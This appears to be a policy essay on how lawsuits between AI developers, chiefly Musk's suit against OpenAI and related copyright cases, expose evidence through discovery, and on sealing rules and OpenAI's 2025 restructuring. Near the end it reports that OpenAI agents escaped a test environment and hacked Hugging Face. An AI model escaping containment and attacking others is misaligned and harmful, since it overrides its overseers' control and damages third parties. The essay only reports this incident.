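The deleted datasets have limited relevance to safety, since copying a novel without permission does not make a model dangerous. But without them, investigators who wanted to know why GPT-3 produced a harmful answer could not examine everything OpenAI had used to train it. The deletion is thus evidence about how OpenAI kept records of its models, although GPT-3 is an old model and the company's practices may have changed.

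User conversations also became relevant because the news organisations wanted to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. In May 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to keep conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including some that users had chosen to delete. The law firm Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025) presents her orders as an attempt to balance openness about AI systems with data privacy. OpenAI's general duty to keep new conversations ended in September 2025.

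Wang then ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected in its *Memorandum of Law* (2025), citing research on how people can be identified from supposedly anonymous data. Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

A safety researcher could learn a lot from such a sample, such as how ChatGPT responded to messages with signs of suicidal thoughts or intentions. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contained such signs. At that rate, 20 million conversations would include about 10,000 of these messages even if each conversation had only one message from a user. The news organisations' experts have no reason to check those responses because they are looking for copied articles.

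Wang has applied the relevance rule against both sides. She refused OpenAI and Microsoft's demand for information about the Times' own use of AI because it was irrelevant. A few days later, according to SDNY Blog's *Magistrate Judge Wang*, she partly granted the Times' request for messages that the defendants' employees had sent on X. OpenAI had argued that a California law stopped it from asking employees for access to their accounts.

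Publishers also have less reason than rival AI developers to fear retaliation. OpenAI could not easily respond to the Times' questions about training data with equally awkward ones, because the Times had not trained a competing chatbot.

Authors have made similar discoveries at other AI companies. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a suit over roughly 500,000 pirated books, after the case revealed that it had downloaded millions. In a suit against Meta, authors obtained messages in which employees worried about downloading pirated books on company computers. These plaintiffs learned much more about training data than any AI developer has by suing a rival, but they too had little reason to ask about safety tests.

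### What each claim produced

| Claim and case | What it makes relevant | Safety-relevant facts obtained | How the case ended or stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets: xAI v. OpenAI | Recruitment, copied files and xAI's security | Unproven allegations that engineers took xAI's files | Dismissed with prejudice in June 2026; xAI gave notice of appeal |
| Trade secrets and contract: Apple v. OpenAI | Job interviews, employees' devices and hardware plans | Unproven allegations about weak control of confidential files | OpenAI countersued in November 2026 |
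| Antitrust: X Corp. and xAI v. Apple and OpenAI | The ChatGPT deal and competition between chatbots | None apparent | Apple settled; trial against OpenAI due in March 2027 |
| Contract: distillation | Accounts, prompts and training data | xAI's partial use of distillation, which Musk acknowledged in a different case | No suit between leading developers apparent |
| Copyright: Thomson Reuters v. Ross | The source of training data and its effect on the market | Little beyond how Ross obtained its data | Ruling for Thomson Reuters in February 2025; Ross appealed |
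| Copyright, not a competitor suit: authors and news organisations v. OpenAI | Training data, ChatGPT's answers and reasons for deleting data | OpenAI's deletion of two training datasets | Stein upheld the order for 20 million conversations in January 2026 |

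## Who gets to see the evidence

A document can be relevant to a lawsuit and still never reach the public. Suppose a rival has sued a developer for advertising months of safety testing, and in a memo one of the developer's engineers complains that testers had only three days with the new model. The developer may claim the memo is privileged. If that fails, it can restrict the memo to the rival's outside lawyers and ask the judge to seal any copy those lawyers file. The companies may also settle before anyone uses the memo. The public is likely to hear about it only if a judge refuses to seal it or a lawyer shows it to a witness in open court.

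### Getting the memo out of the company

Even when a document is relevant, a judge may refuse to make a company hand over the discussions behind it. In the antitrust suit over ChatGPT and the iPhone, xAI argued that Apple had promoted OpenAI's products as the safest AI chatbot while limiting its own employees' use of them. xAI asked for every document about Apple's internal AI policies. In *X Corp. v. Apple Inc* (2026), Judge Ray of the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas replied that a company might want safeguards even for the safest product on the market. He ordered Apple to hand over the policies but not the documents behind them. Those documents might have shown what concerns, if any, Apple had about ChatGPT.

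Privilege protects confidential communications with a lawyer made to get legal advice. The engineer's memo might qualify if the engineer wrote it to ask a company lawyer about legal risks, but the developer can't make an ordinary complaint privileged by copying in a lawyer. The developer has to list what it withholds, so the rival can challenge the claim. In October 2025, for example, Judge Wang rejected most of OpenAI's privilege claims over Slack messages and emails about AI training and pirated books because the communications did not qualify as legal advice, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025).

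### What the rival may do with it

Once the rival's lawyers have the memo, a protective order usually stops them from publishing it. The constitutional test for these orders comes from the US Supreme Court's decision in *Seattle Times Co. v. Rhinehart* (1984). The leader of a small religious group had sued two newspapers over articles about the group, and the newspapers demanded the names of its donors. The trial judge ordered the group to provide them but barred the newspapers from publishing what they learned through discovery about its finances, members and donors.

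The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the order. A judge can restrict what a litigant publishes if there is good cause, the order covers only pretrial discovery, and the litigant remains free to publish the same information obtained from another source. Justice Lewis Powell accepted that the public might well be interested in the material, but reasoned that the newspapers had it only because a court had forced the group to hand it over, and that discovery had never been a public source of information.

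A rival's lawyers could therefore hold clear evidence of rushed testing and have no right to show it to a reporter or a regulator. If the engineer separately gave the memo to a newspaper, the rival could quote the newspaper. Breaking a protective order can be expensive. Levine and Girion (2019), in *The Federal Judiciary in the 21st Century*, told Congress about David Egilman, an expert witness who gave The New York Times records about Eli Lilly's antipsychotic drug Zyprexa. Egilman agreed to pay Lilly $100,000, and about a year later the company pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $1.4 billion over illegal marketing of the drug.

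According to a guide from the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, a company is supposed to show good cause for each document it wants to protect. But judges often sign a blanket order that lets each side label its own documents, and nobody checks a label until someone objects. The labels in the *ITRenew, Inc. v. Blancco Technology Group* order are typical. One, "attorneys' eyes only," covers extremely sensitive material that could seriously harm a company if the other side saw it, and another covers source code.

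Such labels suit disputes between competitors because they prevent a company from using a lawsuit to study its rival's products. In January 2026 Judge Lin suggested using controls from patent cases in xAI's trade secret suit, according to the Daily Journal's *Federal judge weighs staying discovery in xAI suit against OpenAI* (2026). But usually only outside lawyers and approved experts can read the memo, so the company receiving it can't show it to its own safety staff, who might know at once whether three days of testing was reckless.

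### Code and training data in locked rooms

AI companies have obtained even tighter controls for their most sensitive material. In 2024, authors suing OpenAI agreed that their representatives would view its training data in a secure room at its San Francisco headquarters, on a computer with no internet connection. Futurism reported that OpenAI had never let an outside party see that data. The New York Times' experts faced similar conditions for ChatGPT's source code.

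In January 2025 a California judge ordered OpenAI to give the authors' lawyers a complete dataset used to train GPT-4, called "English Colang". OpenAI had offered only the documents of 20,000 words or more, and warned that handing over everything would put the data on a less secure system. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) explains that the judge took this warning seriously. The court sealed details such as the dataset's size and told both sides to file their security protocol under seal.

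Sealing the protocol is reasonable because it could help a thief, but sealing also prevents outside security experts from checking whether the protection is good enough.

User conversations need a different kind of protection. In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to remove identifying details from another 88 million ChatGPT logs and produce them in two sets, one of 78 million and one of 10 million. The logs date from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Comparing them with later logs could show how well the filter works, but the plaintiffs' experts would need the court's permission to publish their findings.

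### Why neither side may object

In a trade secret case, the plaintiff has a particularly strong reason to want secrecy, because publishing its secret would destroy it. Waymo, for example, could not explain its lidar designs in public to prove that Uber had taken them. The defendant often has to reveal its own designs to show that they are different, so it wants secrecy too.

Even in a false-advertising case, each company knows that the judge will probably apply the rules it requests for its rival's documents to its own. A plaintiff that fears a countersuit may therefore prefer broad secrecy for both sides. Musk was an unusual plaintiff because he seemed happy to see OpenAI's private records in the news, although he too tried to keep out evidence about his own company.

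Plaintiffs injured by products accept secrecy for another reason. Many can't afford to wait while lawyers argue over confidentiality, and their lawyers get paid only when a case ends, as Claims Journal (2019) reported. Judges want to clear their dockets. Jeremy Fogel, a former federal judge, told Reuters that when quarrelling lawyers finally agree on something, "you're all too happy to accept that."

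Someone outside the case may have to represent the public. DRI (2018), an organisation of defence lawyers, warned its members that advocacy groups and publications often intervene to undo protective orders, and usually succeed. Some interveners learn about the documents from one of the litigants. A rival that can't publish the memo could perhaps tell a newspaper that the case is worth investigating, as long as it didn't reveal the memo's contents.

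### When a judge may seal it

The law favours public access much more once a lawyer files the memo with the court. Two Ninth Circuit decisions set the rules for federal courts in California, where Musk, Apple and xAI all sued OpenAI.

The earlier decision, Kamakana v. City and County of Honolulu (2006), concerned a police officer who said he had lost his place in an elite intelligence unit for reporting other officers' misconduct. The parties had agreed to keep the records secret, and the case settled. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Public access right trumps parties' secrecy agreement* reports that a newspaper asked to see the records and the Ninth Circuit upheld a magistrate judge's decision to release them. To seal documents attached to a summary judgment motion, a litigant must give "compelling reasons" supported by facts. Womble Trade Secrets' *Hawaii Five-O* (2006)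 notes that possible embarrassment or further lawsuits are not enough. Judge Alsup, who later handled Waymo's case, wrote in an *Order Denying Motions to Seal* that the reasons must be as strong as those for closing a courtroom during a trial.

The second case began when car owners sued Chrysler over an allegedly defective part and asked for an order making the company warn other owners. The Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, wanted to read confidential documents that both sides had filed under seal. Chrysler argued that it needed to show only good cause to keep them sealed, the easier test used in discovery, because the request for a warning could not decide the whole case.

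In the Ninth Circuit's *Center for Auto Safety v. Chrysler Group, LLC* (2016), two of the three judges rejected that argument and held that the stricter test applies whenever a motion is "more than tangentially related" to the merits. Judge Sandra Ikuta dissented because she thought the decision broke with precedent and weakened protective orders that companies had relied on. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, made a similar objection, but the Supreme Court declined to hear the case (US Chamber of Commerce, *FCA US LLC v. The Center for Auto Safety*, 2016).

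Under these rules, the developer would need compelling reasons to seal the memo if the rival attached it to a motion about whether the advertising was false. Good cause would be enough if the memo was filed only in a dispute over whose emails to search. If nobody filed it, the public would have no presumed right to see it.

Even under the stricter test, courts accept that harm to a company's competitive position can be a compelling reason to keep a document sealed. The developer would probably argue that the memo reveals how it tests models. A careful judge could black out the methods and release the complaint about the deadline. But that takes time. The dispute over the Chrysler documents was back before the Ninth Circuit (2018) about four years after the Center for Auto Safety first asked for them.

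### Settlement or open court

A settlement can remove documents from public view even after lawyers have filed them. When customers settled a fraud suit against the insurer State Farm in 1998, the judge sealed most of the court file and let State Farm take it away. Outsiders could still read the complaint, the answers and the final judgment, but very little of the evidence. In Corporate Crime Reporter's *Ninth Circuit Hands Safety Advocates Victory Over Chrysler*, Jennifer Bennett, the lawyer who won the Chrysler appeal, said the ruling would make this "settle-and-conceal model" much harder to use. The ruling won't help outsiders see evidence that nobody files before the settlement.

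Parts of Brockman's diary reached open court. OpenAI produced it in discovery, Musk's lawyers attached extracts to their filings, and the court unsealed some of them in January 2026. At the trial in May, Molo questioned Brockman about an entry on what would make him a billionaire, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). The public saw only the extracts that Musk's side found useful or that OpenAI wanted to put in context.

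### From one lawsuit to the next

Other people suing the same company may get its documents without the public seeing them. The Ninth Circuit set out the rule for such requests in *Foltz v. State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company* (2003), where customers with similar claims in other courts wanted to use evidence that the first plaintiffs had collected. It said that courts should generally allow this because it avoids repeating the same discovery.

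The newcomers have to show that the evidence is relevant to their own case, which depends on how far the facts, parties and issues overlap. The judge who issued the protective order only roughly estimates that relevance. If the judge changes the order, the court handling the newcomers' case decides which documents they get. The same limits on use and disclosure can still apply, so sharing under Foltz doesn't make the documents public. A company that relied on a blanket order has a weak objection to sharing, because it never had to justify secrecy for each document.

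Authors and news organisations suing OpenAI for copyright infringement asked Wang, the judge supervising discovery in their case, to make OpenAI hand over material from Musk's lawsuit. Miller reported that in October 2025 Gonzalez Rogers had upheld an order for Sutskever to produce a memo about Brockman. The copyright plaintiffs wanted that memo, Sutskever's other memo to the board and his full deposition. At a hearing on January 15, 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all three for attorneys' eyes only. Her written order seemed to refuse the same request as premature, so Brook and Nelson (2026), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, asked her to clarify it.

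Brockman's diary took longer to obtain. The plaintiffs learned of it only from newly unsealed filings in Musk's case, according to a second letter, Susman Godfrey's *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026). OpenAI had not searched the diary for their case and refused to, suggesting that the company might have no control over a personal diary. The plaintiffs pointed out that OpenAI had already produced it for Musk. Wang granted their request in March, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026).

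On May 21, three days after Musk lost, Wang also ordered OpenAI to produce depositions of Altman, Brockman and Nadella. She noted that the plaintiffs could use them to challenge the same witnesses' later testimony, Miller reported. OpenAI handed over the transcripts without the exhibits that lawyers had shown the witnesses. Wang gave it until the next afternoon to produce the exhibits or face a penalty of $100 a day, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang rebukes OpenAI for failing to produce the exhibits* (2026). The rebuke probably mattered more to OpenAI than such a small penalty.

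A failed competitor suit can therefore keep supplying evidence to other plaintiffs. But these plaintiffs wanted proof that OpenAI was pursuing profit, because a commercial purpose weakens a fair use defence. They had no need to investigate what Sutskever's memos might reveal about safety. A ruling in one case can also be used in another and hurt the company that sued first. In the antitrust suit, Judge Ray cited a July 2025 ruling that Musk controlled his Tesla and SpaceX email accounts, and ordered a search of them. That ruling came from Musk v. Altman, Musk's suit against OpenAI.

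### What sealed evidence has cost

The best data on court secrecy come from lawsuits over dangerous products. Reuters journalists used machine learning to examine 90 million court actions in 3.2 million federal civil suits filed between 2006 and 2016. Levine and Girion testified that judges had let litigants seal material in at least 65% of the product liability cases.

That figure includes legitimate secrets, such as medical records. For *How judges added to the grim toll of opioids* (2019), four Reuters reporters therefore spent several months reading the dockets of 115 of the largest groups of product cases from the previous 20 years, which covered nearly 250,000 individual claims of death or injury. They inferred what the sealed documents contained from unredacted passages and other public filings. Judges had sealed evidence relevant to public health or safety in about half of the 115,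 and gave no explanation in 85% of those. In at least 31, they sealed entire legal arguments about the strength of the evidence.

In 2004, in West Virginia's suit against Purdue Pharma, Judge Booker Stephens ruled that a jury could find Purdue's marketing of OxyContin deceptive, but he sealed the evidence behind his ruling. Purdue then settled for $10 million. Doctors learned only in 2016, when the Los Angeles Times published leaked records, that Purdue knew the drug often wore off before the promised 12 hours. By contrast, Purdue's patent case with Endo reached trial, and Judge Stein quoted internal memos about dosing in a public opinion in January 2004.

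About 245,000 people died of opioid overdoses between the sealing and the leak, but nobody can say how many would have lived if Stephens had released the evidence. Many of them took heroin or other companies' drugs, and doctors might have ignored it. The Reuters reporters chose very large cases, where lawyers exchange more documents and so have more to seal. The lack of explanations is still damning, because the law in most American courts requires judges to weigh the public interest and give reasons. No comparable count exists for lawsuits between competitors.

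### Proposals to open the records

Florida has one of the strongest laws against such secrecy. Its judges may not issue an order that conceals a public hazard, and nobody can enforce an agreement to conceal one. Critics of such laws long relied on a 1991 article by the law professor Arthur Miller, who wrote that no research showed any harm from court secrecy. Miller later told Reuters that the news agency's analysis helps fill that gap. Critics also object that courts already consider public safety when they issue protective orders, as a study for the US Courts found. The Reuters figures suggest that many judges consider it badly or not at all when they decide whether to seal records.

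But Florida's law would do little about AI. It defines a public hazard as something that has caused injury and is likely to do so again, so it might not cover a dangerous model that has not yet hurt anyone. Texas has a broader rule that covers some unfiled discovery about public safety, but not in cases brought to protect trade secrets. Most suits between AI developers are in federal court anyway, where judges generally follow federal rules on secrecy. A federal version would also need an exception for details that could help someone misuse a model, such as a reliable way around its safeguards.

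Limits on secret settlements would stop companies from paying for silence. Plaintiffs' lawyers worry that injured clients would wait longer for money, but a delay matters much less when the plaintiff is a large AI company. A better objection is that rivals could move their disputes into private arbitration, as Samsara and Motive did with their false-advertising claims. The published terms might also reveal only a sum of money. The tobacco companies' 1998 settlement with 46 states was useful to researchers because it required the companies to release more than 26 million pages of records. A similar release by an AI developer would first need a slow security review.

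The American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, has published a narrower proposal, under which a document would automatically lose its confidentiality label if the company failed to defend the label after an objection. This would discourage companies from marking everything secret, but a missed deadline could expose a developer's code. Judges could reasonably exempt code and security details from this rule.

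Clauses that let lawyers send safety evidence to regulators would suit AI best, because officials could see the evidence without it becoming public. In 2016 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration encouraged judges to allow this. The next year the agency opened an investigation into Goodyear tires that depended partly on records an Arizona judge had released. Without such a clause, a lawyer may have to ask permission. Philip Thomas, who represented a nurse suing Purdue, received more than 250 boxes of records and asked to send 21 documents to the FDA. Purdue objected that they were trade secrets, and in 2010 the judge agreed.

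Companies can reasonably worry that an agency might leak their documents or have to release them under a freedom of information request. A rival could also send officials a misleading selection to start an investigation. The clause could address both problems by requiring officials to keep the records confidential and letting the accused company send the rest of them. For AI, the judge would also have to decide who should receive the evidence, since the US has no general AI safety regulator. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has the expertise to assess a model test but can't punish a developer, while a state attorney general has more legal power but usually less expertise. Officials could read the most sensitive files in the kind of offline room that OpenAI has provided for the authors' lawyers.

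## Whether the lawsuits changed what AI developers did

A lawsuit by a competitor works as oversight only if the company it targets behaves better afterwards. Officials can receive clear evidence that a developer rushed its safety tests and still take no action.

In May 2025, OpenAI gave up a plan to free its business from its nonprofit's control, while Musk was asking a court to block the plan. In October it accepted safety conditions from the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Musk's suit may have contributed to these changes, but so may pressure from others. Both attorneys general were reviewing the plan themselves, and former employees and nonprofits were campaigning against it.

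### What would count as evidence

Court orders are the easiest kind of influence to recognise, because when a developer complies with one, the cause is clear. No suit between competing AI developers appears to have produced an order requiring, for example, that a developer let outsiders test its models. The orders against OpenAI have concerned a trademark, interview guides and copies of employees' devices. Even if Musk had won everything he asked for, the court would have changed who ran and owned OpenAI, and any effect on testing would have been indirect.

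Settlements are harder to judge because companies often keep the terms secret. A published promise to test models differently would be good evidence of a change, as would a new testing policy that a company adopted just after settling and attributed to the settlement. X Corp. and SpaceXAI settled with Apple on confidential terms, but a safety clause would be surprising because that dispute was about which chatbots Apple put on the iPhone.

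A lawsuit could also influence developers through officials. The best evidence of this would be a regulator citing a fact from the suit in a demand about safety, especially a fact that no newspaper had already printed. An official acting after a trial isn't enough evidence, since officials have other sources.

Pressure on a company's reputation or funding is the hardest to prove. An investor, customer or director would have to say that the suit made them ask for safer practices, or internal records would have to show it. A lower valuation would not be enough, because investors could have been worried about Musk's demand for $150 billion rather than about OpenAI's models.

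### OpenAI gives up its plan

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a stated social purpose as well as its shareholders' interests. The new company would run the business, and the nonprofit would no longer be in charge. The nonprofit would own shares in the company and spend money on charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

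Musk asked Gonzalez Rogers to block the conversion until a trial. She refused in March 2025 but offered him an early trial. She also wrote that if his donations had created a charitable trust, preventing a breach would be in the public interest. Some commentators read this as a hint to the two attorneys general, who had clear standing to challenge the conversion. Others thought she was applying the usual test for an injunction. The second reading fits her wording better, because her remark depended on whether a trust existed, and she had called that a toss-up. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a law professor, told Fortune (2025) that a donor without a binding contract can't stop a nonprofit from becoming a for-profit company.

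After the ruling, OpenAI still faced two funding deadlines. Investors who had put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not convert within two years. According to the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026), SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, agreed to invest $40 billion, but half of that depended on OpenAI removing its limits on investors' profits by early 2026. A trial could have made OpenAI miss both deadlines, so it had good reason to find a structure that judges and attorneys general would accept.

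These deals also suggest that the biggest investors were pushing for the conversion. However, TechRepublic's *OpenAI Backtracks, Says Nonprofit Will Retain Control* (2025) lists investors, critics and state officials among those whose pressure led OpenAI to keep its nonprofit in charge. Some investors may have preferred a safer legal position, but OpenAI stood to get more money by loosening its old structure.

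In April 2025, former OpenAI employees, experts on law and AI, and nonprofit leaders published an open letter to the attorneys general under the name Not for Private Gain (2025). The signatories warned that the plan threatened OpenAI's founding purpose and would remove the safeguards protecting it, according to ProMarket (2025). Nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations separately petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. On May 5, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control.

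### The terms of October 2025

The attorneys general then spent months negotiating the details. Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings hired outside lawyers and the financial adviser Moelis to examine the deal. In late October, both attorneys general agreed not to object to it after obtaining 20 concessions, by the count in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). The table draws on the campaigners' comparison of the old structure, the original proposal and the result.

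| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 proposal | October 2025 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Does the nonprofit control the business? | Yes | No | It appoints the company's directors and approves safety decisions |
| Can the attorneys general supervise? | Yes, through the nonprofit | No | Yes, over the nonprofit's powers and the agreed terms |
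| Must most directors be independent? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does the nonprofit govern AGI? | Yes | No | No |

Several of the terms concern safety. In decisions about safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. The Safety and Security Committee, a small group of directors, remains part of the nonprofit. Under OpenAI's agreement with the California Department of Justice (2025), a contract gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety. The committee can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

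The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend its meetings and must receive any safety information board members get. OpenAI must also publish a yearly report on progress towards its mission, and its senior managers must be available to meet Bonta's staff every quarter. The staff can ask about any model at those meetings, whereas a rival's lawyers would have to persuade a judge that the question was relevant to a legal claim.

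However, the committee already had most of these powers. California's agreement refers to a board resolution from September 2024 and describes the power to halt a release as one the committee "has and will continue to have". So the attorneys general mostly protected an existing safeguard from a plan that might have weakened it, and made it harder to remove later. That is a real benefit, but it did not require OpenAI to test its models more carefully than before, because none of the terms sets a minimum testing period or requires a particular test. OpenAI could give its testers only three days and still meet every condition, as long as the committee approved.

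Critics questioned how effective the terms would be. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The headline of CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) said critics considered the deal "full of holes".

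The Not For Private Gain campaigners were more positive and called the result a substantial improvement on the original proposal. But they pointed out that, with one exception, the same people sat on both boards, and that part-time directors without full-time staff could hardly check the work of thousands of employees. They also worried that the nonprofit's directors might be less willing to delay a profitable model because the nonprofit will receive extra shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years.

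### Who changed OpenAI's mind

None of the main participants credited Musk's lawsuit with the change. In its May announcement, OpenAI (2025) said it made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the offices of the two attorneys general. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. The campaigners thanked former employees, other public advocates, the attorneys general and the people who signed their letter. Musk's lead lawyer, Marc Toberoff, did not want credit for the October deal. He said the attorneys general "cannot sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025).

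These statements are weaker evidence than they look. OpenAI was fighting Musk in court and had good reason not to say that his suit had worked. By April 2026 it was asking both attorneys general to investigate him for "improper and anti-competitive behavior" (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware*, 2026). Elected officials also have reasons to claim success. OpenAI's thanks to civic leaders may also have been partly politeness, since ten days later its lawyers told Bonta that the petition from nonprofits and labour leaders contained "serious misconceptions" (OpenAI, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action*, 2025).

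Jennings opened her review on October 9, 2024, in response to news that OpenAI planned to convert. Musk had already sued by then, but her office's account does not mention him. Public Citizen had been complaining about OpenAI since the board fired Altman in 2023, according to The Markup (2025). Public Citizen's *New Musk Lawsuit Provides Evidence that OpenAI Has Abandoned its Nonprofit Mission* explains that the group had already asked Bonta to investigate when it wrote to him again with claims from Musk's complaint. The suit therefore gave critics more material, but they had started without it.

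The attorneys general also had much more power over the plan than Musk did. Under Delaware law, Jennings represents the people a nonprofit exists to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. Musk had to argue for years that his donations gave him standing. Bonta could have helped him by joining the suit, but his office declined in April 2025 because it did not see how the suit served the public interest, according to Reuters' *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2025).

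Another rival AI developer, Meta, went to the same official without suing anyone. In December 2024 it wrote to Bonta asking him to stop the conversion, arguing that other startups could copy OpenAI and enjoy a nonprofit's tax advantages until they began to make money. Outsiders can't tell whether this influenced Bonta, but a letter is far cheaper than a lawsuit, and Meta sent its letter directly to someone who could act on it.

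Musk's suit probably helped. It led to a public ruling that treated the legality of the conversion as an open question, and it kept the threat of a trial alive for more than a year. It also gave other critics a way to object in court. Encode, an AI policy group whose representative later signed the campaigners' statement, filed a brief supporting Musk's request to block the conversion, and twelve former OpenAI employees offered a brief in April 2025. The suit may also have made OpenAI more eager for the attorneys general's approval, because it could hope to show that approval to a judge, though Gonzalez Rogers eventually kept the agreements from the jury.

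Musk also put pressure on OpenAI outside court. In February 2025 he led a $97.4 billion bid for the assets the nonprofit controlled. The Financial Times reported that month that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit special voting powers to fend off a hostile takeover. Some of the nonprofit's control over the company's directors may therefore come from OpenAI's wish to keep Musk out, and have little to do with his lawsuit or safety.

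Fortune (2025) named regulators, AI safety advocates and competitors among the plan's critics, and all of them probably mattered. The attorneys general look like the main cause of the change, because both could have reviewed the plan and refused to accept it even if Musk had not sued. Without them, OpenAI would have faced Musk, who had failed to get an injunction and, as a jury later found, had sued too late. Former employees and nonprofits told the attorneys general which issues to be concerned about, and Musk's suit added an unknown amount of pressure.

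Discovery probably contributed little. The attorneys general signed their agreements before the court unsealed extracts from Brockman's diary and before a jury heard Murati's testimony. Any effect the suit had in 2025 came mainly from its existence and from documents Musk already had.

California's agreement left one way to use later evidence. Bonta agreed not to object on the condition that OpenAI had not withheld any facts material to his review, so if the trial had revealed such a fact, he could have argued that OpenAI had broken the condition. There is no public sign that he has tried, and he may have had little basis for it, since the Wall Street Journal had published the essentials of Murati's story about the safety review seven months before he signed.

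### What officials did with the trial evidence

The trial did attract officials' attention, but they were mostly interested in financial matters. On May 8, 2026, while witnesses were still testifying, James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee (2026), wrote to Altman about possible conflicts of interest. He cited a Reuters report on that week's testimony, which disclosed that Brockman held stakes in two startups Altman had backed and a share of Altman's family fund.

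Comer relied at least as much on The Wall Street Journal. It had reported in April that Altman proposed that OpenAI invest roughly $500 million in Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which he had personally invested $375 million. The deal would have valued Helion at about $35 billion, more than six times its previous value. At the trial, OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, called Altman "transparent" and said he had stayed out of the discussions about Helion, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO*.

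Comer asked OpenAI to provide, by May 22, a briefing from one of its senior officers and documents about its audit committee and conflict-of-interest policies. He did not demand Altman's testimony, although The Decoder reported that he had. Nor did he ask about model testing, release decisions or the deployment safety board. The inquiry appears to have produced no public result.

Four days after Comer's letter, a group of state attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share offerings, to check OpenAI's filings carefully when it sells shares to the public. The Decoder names six of them, all Republicans, but Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026) counts Montana's attorney general and nine others. The attorneys general feared that state pension funds would have to buy OpenAI's shares through index funds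 and would lose money if Altman's private investments had influenced the company's deals. It is unclear whether the SEC acted on the request. Its staff publish their comments on a share offering only after they finish reviewing it.

Both letters concern whether Altman put his own finances ahead of OpenAI's. Neither Comer nor the attorneys general asked OpenAI to change how it develops models, though one could argue that an executive who puts his own finances ahead of his company's might also put profit ahead of safety.

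Florida came closer to using the trial to address safety. On June 1, two weeks after the verdict, its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman, accusing them of misleading people about ChatGPT's safety. The complaint includes two quotations from Brockman's diary, which Florida's lawyers took from news coverage of the trial. In one, Brockman wrote that "making the money for us sounds great and all." The state uses both quotations to argue that OpenAI's leaders were planning to make a profit as early as 2017.

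Florida's lawyers used other sources to show that ChatGPT was dangerous, citing academic studies, news reports and complaints by injured users and their families. They cited the New Yorker article from April to support their claim that Altman disregarded safety. Musk's suit gave Florida some evidence of motive, but the state got detailed accounts of harm from injury suits and would almost certainly have had a case without the diary.

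Officials asked much more about safety after OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, escaped from a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* (Mack, 2026) reported on August 3 that 15 Republican attorneys general had told Altman to keep evidence about the attack. A week later, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) described two letters in which 51 members of Congress asked both companies to explain how their agents had escaped and called for hearings. These officials were reacting to a recent attack, whereas Murati's testimony concerned a model released in 2023, whose review had eventually taken place.

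### Safety practice after the trial

OpenAI became more cautious in the autumn of 2026. Reuters reported in late September that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. That is reason enough to hold back a model, and nothing public appears to connect the decision to any lawsuit.

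The litigation may have influenced OpenAI less directly, by making its managers less willing to overrule their safety testers after hostile lawyers read Murati's account back to them. But showing this would require a memo, a board minute or a manager's statement. Without such evidence, the simpler explanation is that the test results worried OpenAI, especially so soon after its agents had hacked another company.

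The news about Astra came out on September 28, the same day that Florida asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). OpenAI can hardly have shelved the model because of a request made that day, but Florida's suit had been running since June and could have been one of several reasons for caution.

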